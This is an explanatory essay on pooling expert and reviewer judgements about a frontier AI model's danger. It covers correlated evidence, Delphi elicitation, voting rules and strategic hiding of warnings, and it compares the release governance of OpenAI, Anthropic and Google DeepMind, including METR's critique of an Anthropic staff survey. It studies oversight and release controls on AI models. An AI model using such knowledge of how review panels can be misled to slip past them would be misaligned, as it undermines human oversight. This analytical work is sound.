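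Suppose that a developer's test gives a warning 54 per cent of the time if the models are dangerous and 14 per cent of the time if they are safe. A developer that gets a warning reports a 30 per cent chance that the models are dangerous, and one that doesn't reports about 6 per cent. If all three developers read the same test and it gives a warning, each expects the others to report 30 per cent. If each ran its own test, a developer with a warning thinks any given rival has a 26 per cent chance of having got one too, so it expects the others to report about 12 per cent on average. If all three then report 30 per cent, the gap between 30 and 12 is a sign that they hold different evidence.

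The simplest form of the method, the minimal pivot, adds this gap to the average, giving 30 + (30 − 12) = 48 per cent. That improves on 30 but is still far below 86. Rilling (2024) proposed a stronger correction for the same bias in *Neutral Pivoting*. Palley reported three experiments, two of them in real-world settings, in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, and minimal pivoting could do significantly better than a plain average in them. When people estimated the bias of a coin, however, Palley and Soll found that the method worked best for coins close to 50 per cent and less well near 100 or near 0, where estimates of catastrophic risk usually lie.

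### What groups leave unsaid

Sharing the evidence in a group discussion would be simpler, but experiments suggest that people often fail to share what they know, even when they have nothing to hide.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 items. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while B and C each had only four good points. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each member. Together, the four students still had enough information to see that A was best. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

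Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. Stasser and Titus had warned all the students that others in their group might know things they didn't. In one version of the experiment, most members initially favoured B, and talking made this worse, as support for B rose from 61 to 75 per cent and support for A fell from 25 to 20. The seven groups that chose A despite having divided information all had at least two members who preferred A before the discussion.

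Probability explains part of this. Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will then come up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus also argued that people mostly mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussions, students in the groups with divided information remembered more good points about the winner than before, although most of them had read those points at the start.

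Lu, Yuan and McLeod later combined 65 studies of this kind. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups tended to spend a greater proportion of the discussion on shared information.

*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which most groups chose an inferior option even though everyone had the same goal and was paid for good decisions, so a lack of effort by students may not explain such results. Disagreement before the discussion may help more than payment. Stasser and Titus expected it to help but found no sign that it did, whereas Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested 135 groups of three in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*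 and concluded that it improved decisions.

A hidden profile can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose that three teams know of the same two reassuring tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and that each team has also seen a different warning sign with a ratio of 3. (*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom example with the same structure.) From a prior of 10 per cent, each team arrives at 3.6 per cent. Averaging their estimates also gives 3.6 per cent. Multiplying the three reports as if they were independent gives 0.4 per cent, because this counts the reassuring tests three times. Combining all the evidence, two reassuring tests and three warnings, gives 25 per cent. No formula can recover this figure from the three reports, because the teams would have reported the same estimates if they had all seen the same warning sign.

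### Asking experts in rounds

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for getting estimates from experts without the usual faults of a meeting. The best known is the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes the method's core as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Recent studies of AI risk have often used a variant called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which runs roughly as follows.

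1. The organisers define the question, including the period it covers and what counts as the harm.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. For each quantity, the expert states a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range.
3. The organisers show everyone the answers and the reasons.
4. The experts discuss their differences with a facilitator. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.
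5. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
6. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, often a linear pool with equal weights.

A classic Delphi keeps the experts apart throughout and may run for more rounds. In both versions, experts give their own judgements before they hear anyone else's, and there is evidence that this helps. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports experiments with Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings, in which the consensus was more accurate when users couldn't see other forecasts before making their own. The website then adopted blind forecasting. A company that surveys its own staff about a model, as Anthropic does, can take the same precaution.

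In 1991 Roger Cooke proposed giving experts unequal weights based on how well they answer test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. With 20 questions, about one true answer should fall in the lowest range, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest.

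An expert's calibration score in Cooke's method is the probability that someone whose stated ranges were accurate would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose results were 2, 8, 8 and 2 would score about 0.62. One with 5, 5, 5 and 5, who was far too sure that the answers would fall in the middle ranges, would score about 0.0001. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by being vague. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off, and the organisers use the weights in a linear pool. Like some other scoring rules, the method gives experts no reason in the long run to misstate their beliefs.

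Good test questions are hard to find for AI risk. Organisers can ask about next month's benchmark scores, but someone who predicts those well may be no better than others at judging the chance of a catastrophe. Cooke's weights also don't correct for overlapping evidence. Even if the three developers had perfect records, a weighted average of their reports would still be 30 per cent. The written reasons in a Delphi study are more useful here, because a reader can see when two experts are relying on the same test.

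### Expert panels on AI risk

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on measuring AI risk, has run two such exercises on cyberattacks. In the first, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 specialists to an online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Seven completed it, but the organisers excluded the answers of two who had misread the question. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with the help of an AI model. They were asked to assume a 25 per cent chance without AI, and to judge the model by the hardest problem it could solve from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent for models of that time, and at 40 to 65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

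Much of that second range came from a split between two discussion groups that had received identical material. On the fourth of five exercises, the three experts in one group began at 40, 55 and 60 per cent and ended at 55, 60 and 60. The two in the other group began at 32 and 35, and both ended at 33. The first group had decided that many criminals lack technical skill, so an able model would help them a great deal. The second thought that tidy exercises have little to do with the messy work of building real malware. The groups remained far apart after discussion, but if there had been only one, its members' agreement would have looked like a reliable answer. The panel was tiny and had 15 minutes for each exercise, but the disagreement identified what further research would have to settle.

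The second exercise was more thorough. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. For one model, of a ransomware attack on a smaller company, the researchers ran a two-round IDEA study. They approached 43 experts and only nine accepted, partly because the study asked each expert for up to 50 sets of estimates.

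The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline, which would imply that AI hinders the attackers. SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as people with equal access to the facts arguably should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38. A low correlation may mean that the expert is overconfident, or that the expert knows something the others don't.

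SaferAI combined the answers by running a simulation that drew on each expert equally often, which amounts to a linear pool with equal weights. Each run took all its figures from one expert, so that someone who was pessimistic about one step remained so about the next.

For the other eight risk models, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human panel's estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human ones. Since they all came from one model with one set of training data, their agreement should probably count for little more than a single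 opinion. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on any of the exact numbers. They assumed the state of the art as of October 2025, which newer AI models have since surpassed.

The largest recent panel covered a much wider field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks, run in late 2025 with 272 experts. Participants rated only the risks in which they had expertise. A "catastrophic" outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or harm to society on a comparable scale. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12 per cent if people made practical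 and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

The 21.5 per cent average has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent. This interval shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't account for mistakes that most of them share. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind, since a loss of 100 billion dollars is far easier to imagine than a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for a far worse catastrophe that kills some 800 million people.

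A panel of this kind estimates the danger from AI in general over five years, so a developer could at most use its estimate as a prior when judging a particular model. The developer would then have to leave out any published evidence the panel had already considered, to avoid counting it twice.

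## Turning several judgements into one decision

Once several parties have pooled their evidence into one estimate, someone still has to decide how much danger is too much. That depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or to hold back a safe one.

### A limit based on costs

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. B is the benefit lost by holding back a safe model, and C is the harm done by releasing a dangerous one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × C, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Release is the better choice when pC < (1 − p)B, which is the same as

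p < B/(B + C)

The limit is 50 per cent if C equals B, and 5 per cent if C is 19 times B. The three developers each reported a risk of 30 per cent after reading the same evidence. One that thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should release, while one that thinks a wrongful release is 19 times worse should hold back. Because they already agree about the risk, exchanging more test results may not settle their disagreement, and they need to discuss B and C.

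B is often smaller than it looks, because holding back a model is rarely permanent. Suppose C equals B, another month of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would lose 2 per cent of B. The limit for releasing today then falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

C differs from one harm to another, so a panel may need several limits. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommended accepting lower probabilities for worse outcomes, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does with a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Their example of a limit for catastrophes was 0.1 per cent, which in the formula above means treating the harm as 999 times as large as the benefit.

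### Voting rules and their errors

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and five reviewers each run one test on it. Each test is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous, and the tests are independent. If each reviewer votes according to their own result, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule for release | Dangerous model released | Safe model held back |
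|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough | 83% | 0.2% |
| Majority of the five | 16% | 16% |
| Majority, and one named reviewer has a veto | 10% | 36% |
| All five must agree | 0.2% | 83% |
| Hold by default: three votes needed, but two reviewers have no result | 3% | 66% |

A veto works better when the person who holds it is well informed. If the named reviewer's test were right 90 per cent of the time, the third rule would release 3 per cent of dangerous models and hold back 18 per cent of safe ones.

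In the last row, a reviewer without a result counts as not having approved. If the panel instead released every model unless three reviewers objected, the two figures would swap, and 66 per cent of dangerous models would be released. The default therefore matters a great deal when evidence is missing, as it often is shortly before a launch.

Requiring a safety case is one way to make withholding a model the default. The developer has to supply a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and a regulator or an industry committee assesses that argument. Clymer and colleagues suggested that the assessors also review a "risk case" arguing the opposite, as in a trial. They wanted auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

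The details of a board's voting rules can also affect whether a model is released. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, pointed out that on a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but a majority of those present is only four if seven attend. They also warned that requiring too large a majority could bias a board towards inaction. Inaction blocks a release that needs the board's approval, but allows one that the board can only vote to stop.

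The consequences of a wrong decision determine how many favourable results a panel should require. With five tests of this kind, the probability of danger is 1.4 per cent if all five results are favourable, 7 per cent if four are, and 30 per cent if three are. A panel that accepts a probability of danger of up to 50 per cent should therefore release the model after three favourable results. It should require four if its limit is 10 per cent, and all five if its limit is 5 per cent.

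### When more reviewers help

Each reviewer in the table is right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority of the five is right 84 per cent of the time. The majority's figure would be 92 per cent with 11 reviewers and 97 per cent with 21. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows, provided that members make independent errors and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right whichever answer is true.

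Five people who read the same test report don't make independent errors, so their five votes are no more reliable than one. Even a partial overlap in evidence limits how much a larger panel can improve the decision. If all the reviewers rely on a set of tests that makes one dangerous model in ten look safe, adding more reviewers won't bring the share of dangerous models they approve much below 10 per cent.

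The other condition, that members are right more often than not, can fail less obviously. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List gave the example of someone who is right 65 per cent of the time about each of two separate claims. When both claims are true, that person will accept both only 42 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.65). A large group of such people would reliably get each claim right but reject the conclusion that depends on both.

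### Voting on an argument with two premises

Safety arguments usually have this form. Suppose a developer's policy allows release only if the safeguards hold and the developer would detect any misuse that got past them. Three reviewers consider the evidence.

| | Safeguards hold | Misuse would be detected | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
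| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and it later became known as the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that it can be worse with three premises, using the example of three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different premise, so two of the three accept each premise, but all three oppose the purchase.

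Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements if it has to

- accept any combination of individually consistent opinions,
- treat all members alike, and
- treat all propositions alike.

The theorem covers majority voting, and it also covers rules that require two-thirds or unanimity.

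Groups can get around this problem by giving something up. They can let one person settle conflicts, or vote on some propositions and derive the rest. They can also leave a proposition undecided unless a very large majority supports or rejects it. This suits a panel that withholds release by default, since an undecided premise means no release yet. The conflict doesn't arise if an odd number of reviewers can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The majority will then always agree with the person in the middle. This might happen if reviewers differed only in how much they trusted the developer. The reviewers in the table can't be lined up this way because Reviewers 2 and 3 have opposite worries.

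### Premises or conclusion?

A panel that votes on the premises would release the model in the table, while a panel that votes on the conclusion would hold it back. Any reviewer who accepts the conclusion must accept both premises, so voting on the conclusion is always at least as strict as voting on the premises. The figures for five reviewers, each independently right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, show the size of the difference.

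| | Both premises true: model released | One premise false: model released |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | 70% | 14% |
| Vote on the conclusion | 48% | 7% |

Voting on the conclusion halves the wrongful releases but holds back more than half of the safe models. A panel that considers a wrongful release much worse than a delay may accept that tradeoff. As the panel grows, though, voting on the premises becomes more reliable, while voting on the conclusion comes to block nearly every safe model.

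List also described a case in which voting on the premises is dangerous. A space agency's board must decide whether a shuttle is safe, and the shuttle is safe only if every component works. The experts may be good at sensing that something is wrong but poor at finding the faulty part. If they suspect different components, a majority will judge each one sound, and the board will approve the launch.

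The same could happen with an AI model protected by seven safeguards. Suppose one has failed, and each of five reviewers has a 70 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong but is equally likely to blame any of the seven. A majority will blame the same safeguard only about 6 per cent of the time, so if the reviewers vote on each safeguard separately, the developer will release the model in 94 per cent of cases. If they vote instead on whether the model is safe, the developer will release it in 16 per cent of cases.

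Reviewers should therefore vote on whatever they can judge best. Specialists who have tested separate safeguards may know more about the premises, while people who have used the model for weeks may be better at judging whether it is safe overall. If a panel votes on both and the results conflict, it has reason to look further before releasing the model.

Small doubts can add up in a long argument, even when everyone accepts every premise. Clymer and colleagues set out a standard six-premise argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. One premise is that the testers brought out the model's full abilities, and another is that they were about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. If each premise is 99 per cent certain and they are independent, there is about a 6 per cent chance that at least one is false. The model may be safe anyway, but the argument alone would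 not show that the risk is below a limit of 5 per cent.

Voting on premises also gives people a reason to misstate their views. Reviewer 2 thinks the safeguards hold but opposes the release, and can block it by also voting "no" on the safeguards. The record would then show a majority doubting the safeguards, and engineers might spend weeks fixing the wrong thing. List reported a proof that a vote on the premises leads to the same decision as a vote on the conclusion if everyone cares mainly about the outcome and votes accordingly.

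### Why an honest reviewer might hide a warning

Reviewer 2 misstates a view to win a disagreement. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found that even when all the voters want the same thing, it may not be rational for each to vote according to their own evidence. In game theory terms, honest voting is not always a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

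In the earlier example, five reviewers each have a test that is right 70 per cent of the time. If they think releasing an unsafe model is as bad as holding back a safe one, their limit is 50 per cent. Here the rules also require all five to approve a release. If one reviewer's test gives a warning, the chance that the model is safe is only 30 per cent on that evidence alone, so that reviewer should vote against release.

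But the vote makes a difference only if the other four vote for release. If even one of them votes against, the panel will hold the model back whatever this reviewer does. So the reviewer asks what to believe if the other four have all voted for release. Assuming that they voted honestly, they must have had four favourable results. Each multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3, and the reviewer's own warning multiplies them by 3/7:

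odds of safety = (7/3)⁴ × 3/7 = (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7

That is a probability of about 93 per cent. The reviewer wants the panel to decide correctly, so they vote for release, and nobody else learns of the warning.

All five reviewers can reason this way, so none can safely assume that the others voted honestly. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) analysed this reasoning for a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Releasing a dangerous model corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant. In their model, jurors with evidence of innocence sometimes vote to convict anyway, just often enough that the others' votes to convict exactly balance a juror's own evidence of innocence. For the five reviewers, this balance occurs when each reviewer who has seen a warning sign votes for release 58 per cent of the time.

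When reviewers vote dishonestly under a unanimity rule, the panel releases 18 per cent of dangerous models and holds back 49 per cent of safe ones. If they voted honestly, it would release only 0.2 per cent of the dangerous models. A simple majority rule gives these reviewers no reason to vote dishonestly, and it produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than unanimity with dishonest voting. Adding reviewers under unanimity makes wrongful releases more common, and a panel of 12 releases 21 per cent of dangerous models.

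In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) found that this result also holds when jurors' evidence varies continuously in strength, rather than coming from tests that give only two answers. As the jury grows, the chance of a mistake stays above zero under unanimity but falls to zero under every other rule that requires a fixed share of the votes.

The incentive to hide a warning depends on how much danger the reviewers will accept. If their limit were 5 per cent, a reviewer who had a warning and assumed the other four results were favourable would put the danger at 7 per cent and vote honestly against release. As the earlier figures showed, unanimity suits that limit. Reviewers have a reason to hide warnings when the rule requires more agreement than their limit justifies. A rule can also require too little agreement. Under majority voting with a limit of 5 per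 cent, a reviewer's vote matters when the others are split two against two. A favourable result then lowers the danger only to 30 per cent, so the reviewer should still vote against release.

### How people vote, and what discussion changes

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many people behave as if they calculate what they would believe if everyone else had voted the other way. Participants in groups of three or six received private clues and decided by majority or unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue indicated innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but group decisions less well.

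The theory also leaves out discussion, which most panels have. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), by Coughlan, added limited communication between jurors and identified general conditions under which voting honestly is an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. Duggan and Martinelli accepted that, in the model with two possible signals, a single non-binding vote beforehand is enough for jurors to share everything they know. The five reviewers could start with a show of hands on their test results, see four favourable results and one warning, and then all vote openly for release. Subtler opinions are harder to convey this way.

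A show of hands works because the reviewers have the same limit. Suppose instead that the reviewer with the warning has a limit of 50 per cent and the other four have a limit of 5 per cent. If that reviewer shares the warning, the other four will put the danger at 7 per cent and hold the model back. The reviewer with the warning would rather release it, so has a reason to keep quiet in the discussion as well as in the vote. Timothy Feddersen, one of the two economists behind the jury model, later studied how voting rules affect people's willingness to talk. He told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought.

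Coughlan's other change was to allow mistrials, in which a divided jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. A release panel can do the equivalent by ordering more tests when its reviewers disagree. In the example with equal costs, releasing the model after four favourable results and one warning has an expected harm of 7 per cent of C. If more tests would settle the question for less than that, the reviewer with the warning has good reason to vote honestly.

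Written reasons can help too, especially if each reviewer files their test results before the discussion begins. Anyone can then compare a vote with the evidence behind it, and a reviewer who votes for release despite a warning has to explain why. According to List, open deliberation might discourage people from misstating their views because it makes them more likely to be caught and may lead them to think more about the group's interests. He considered it an open question how reliable either effect is.

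Meeting minutes are a weaker record, because they may show only that five people voted in favour. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, circulates minutes to its members within a week, according to Schuett and colleagues, but does not publish them. The original test results are the most useful record for a release panel to keep. If it turns out that a mistake would do more harm than the panel assumed, someone can apply a stricter limit to those results without guessing what the votes meant.

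## How one company gathers the judgements of its own staff

At OpenAI and Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence about a new model, colleagues review it, and one or two executives decide what to do. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. None of the three has published a rule for counting votes among its reviewers, but Anthropic has come close to using one. In February 2026, its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research was a survey of 16 employees.

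### From test result to release at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents for internal use that are a large advance, and existing models if OpenAI changes the terms of access, for example by releasing the weights.

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. For each test, the company decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a capability threshold. The staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The scores don't bind the SAG, which also considers how reliable the tests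 were.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one, how well the protections worked in tests, and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

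The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year at a time, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so its advice may depend on one person's judgement. The leaders can decide without consulting the SAG, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

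OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require a record of how the group's members were split, so an executive who hears only that the group was in favour can't tell whether it was unanimous. That matters because, in the earlier example of five reviewers, a single warning made danger about five times as likely.

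OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Someone who later sees one of those conditions arise has a reason to reopen the decision. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for most of the detail on who decides.

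### What OpenAI changed after August 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to the breach of Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was also monitoring models more closely throughout development and adding safeguards earlier. Many of its projects involving Astra remained on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. These changes concern safeguards more than who makes the decisions.

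In April 2025 OpenAI had no models at the Critical level, the highest level of danger in its framework, and expected to update the framework before it built one. The update was still unfinished when Astra became the first model to reach that level in September, and there was no public sign of a new version by early December. The people judging Astra were therefore still using the old framework.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The judgement would then come much earlier than release. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.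 Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

There is also a dispute about who prepares the evidence for the SAG, which relies on other people's tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. If the testers now answer to managers responsible for launching products, they have less of the independence that Shevlane and colleagues recommended.

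### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's main document is a risk report on all its public models and some internal ones, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the report goes through these steps:

1. Subject specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
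3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report with the comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They also decide on any plans for development or release.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

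New models often come out between reports. If one is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties also include approving relevant decisions on development and release.

The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But both must approve a risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause doesn't require a board vote. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report.

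Anthropic sends internal critics' comments to the board and the trust along with the risk report, and at least 200 employees can read the final version without redactions. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to someone who doesn't work for the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The board hears about these complaints every quarter, whether or not Anthropic has found them to be true.

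Most of these channels are for breaches of the rules. An employee who thinks Anthropic followed every step but still underestimated the risk can raise this mainly in the round of comments. The policy doesn't require the authors to answer each objection or to count how many readers disagreed with the conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's councils

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives internal councils more formal power than OpenAI gives the SAG. When a model reaches a capability threshold, staff prepare a safety case, and the company makes the model generally available only after the appropriate governance body has found it adequate. The framework names three possible bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It doesn't specify which of them must assess a particular safety case or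 how their members vote.

The councils aren't independent of management. In 2025 company co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Testing staff | Subject specialists | Testing staff |
| Who advises | The SAG, sometimes with outside experts | Colleagues, and usually some outsiders | Internal and outside experts, as needed |
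| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more councils |
| Who else has a say | The board can reverse the decision | The board and trust must approve some reports | The framework names nobody above the councils |
| What happens to dissent | The SAG's reasons go on file, but not necessarily its members' votes | Comments go to the board and trust | The framework has no rule |
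| What the public sees | Test results and reasons for release, with redactions | The risk report, with redactions | Model cards and safety reports |

### Asking sixteen employees

Anthropic used to have a capability threshold for models that could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. By early 2026 its automated tests could no longer show whether a model had reached that threshold, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the top on most of them. In February, Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like".

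Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff. Most of the details come from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose authors saw the questions and some unpublished evidence. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

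Eleven people chose that answer and five didn't. Anthropic then messaged the five directly and concluded that some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, while others had since lowered their estimate of the model's abilities. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a no, but told METR that they "clearly [were] answering something different". In its original review, METR listed the miscount as a significant issue. In the correct count, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, four of them only after the follow-up, and one had not answered. METR left the complaint out of an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

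METR objected mainly to the answer options. Someone who thought the model had a 40 per cent chance of crossing the threshold within three months would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it had almost none. All 16 employees could have ticked that box and still believed, on average, that the chance was 30 per cent. Such a result would be useless to a panel that halts a release at 5 per cent. METR suggested adding an option for "very unlikely", meaning less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

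The wording may have influenced people's answers too. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level in question, and its opening described the survey as one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee could easily tell which answer the company expected.

The follow-up had a similar problem, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. It did not contact anyone who had misread the question and ticked "unlikely", so the follow-up could only reduce the number of worried employees. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had read only summaries of the exchanges. In future surveys, Anthropic could have someone with no stake in the launch interview a random selection of everyone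 who took part.

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent. Overestimating AI in this way would have made the survey's results more cautious. But people may underestimate a model when they have to imagine what it could do with better tools, especially if they haven't used it for long.

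### How much the five answers mattered

If the five initial answers were sincere, they could have completely changed the conclusion. Suppose that each employee, judging independently, has a 40 per cent chance of recognising a model that can replace a junior researcher, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a weaker model can. Suppose also that before the survey there was a 5 per cent chance that the model was over the threshold.

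Each "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 8 (40 ÷ 5), and each "no" has a ratio of about 0.63 (60 ÷ 95). Five yeses and eleven noes give

8⁵ × 0.63¹¹ ≈ 209

which raises the probability from 5 to 92 per cent. With 15 noes and one missing answer, it falls to about 0.005 per cent. Almost everything depends on what happened in the direct messages.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If employees would recognise a model over the threshold 60 per cent of the time, and wrongly say yes 10 per cent of the time, five yeses out of 16 would leave the probability that the model is over the threshold at about 5 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates. Colleagues who use the same model for similar work also don't judge independently, so a real survey is weaker evidence in either direction than these calculations suggest.

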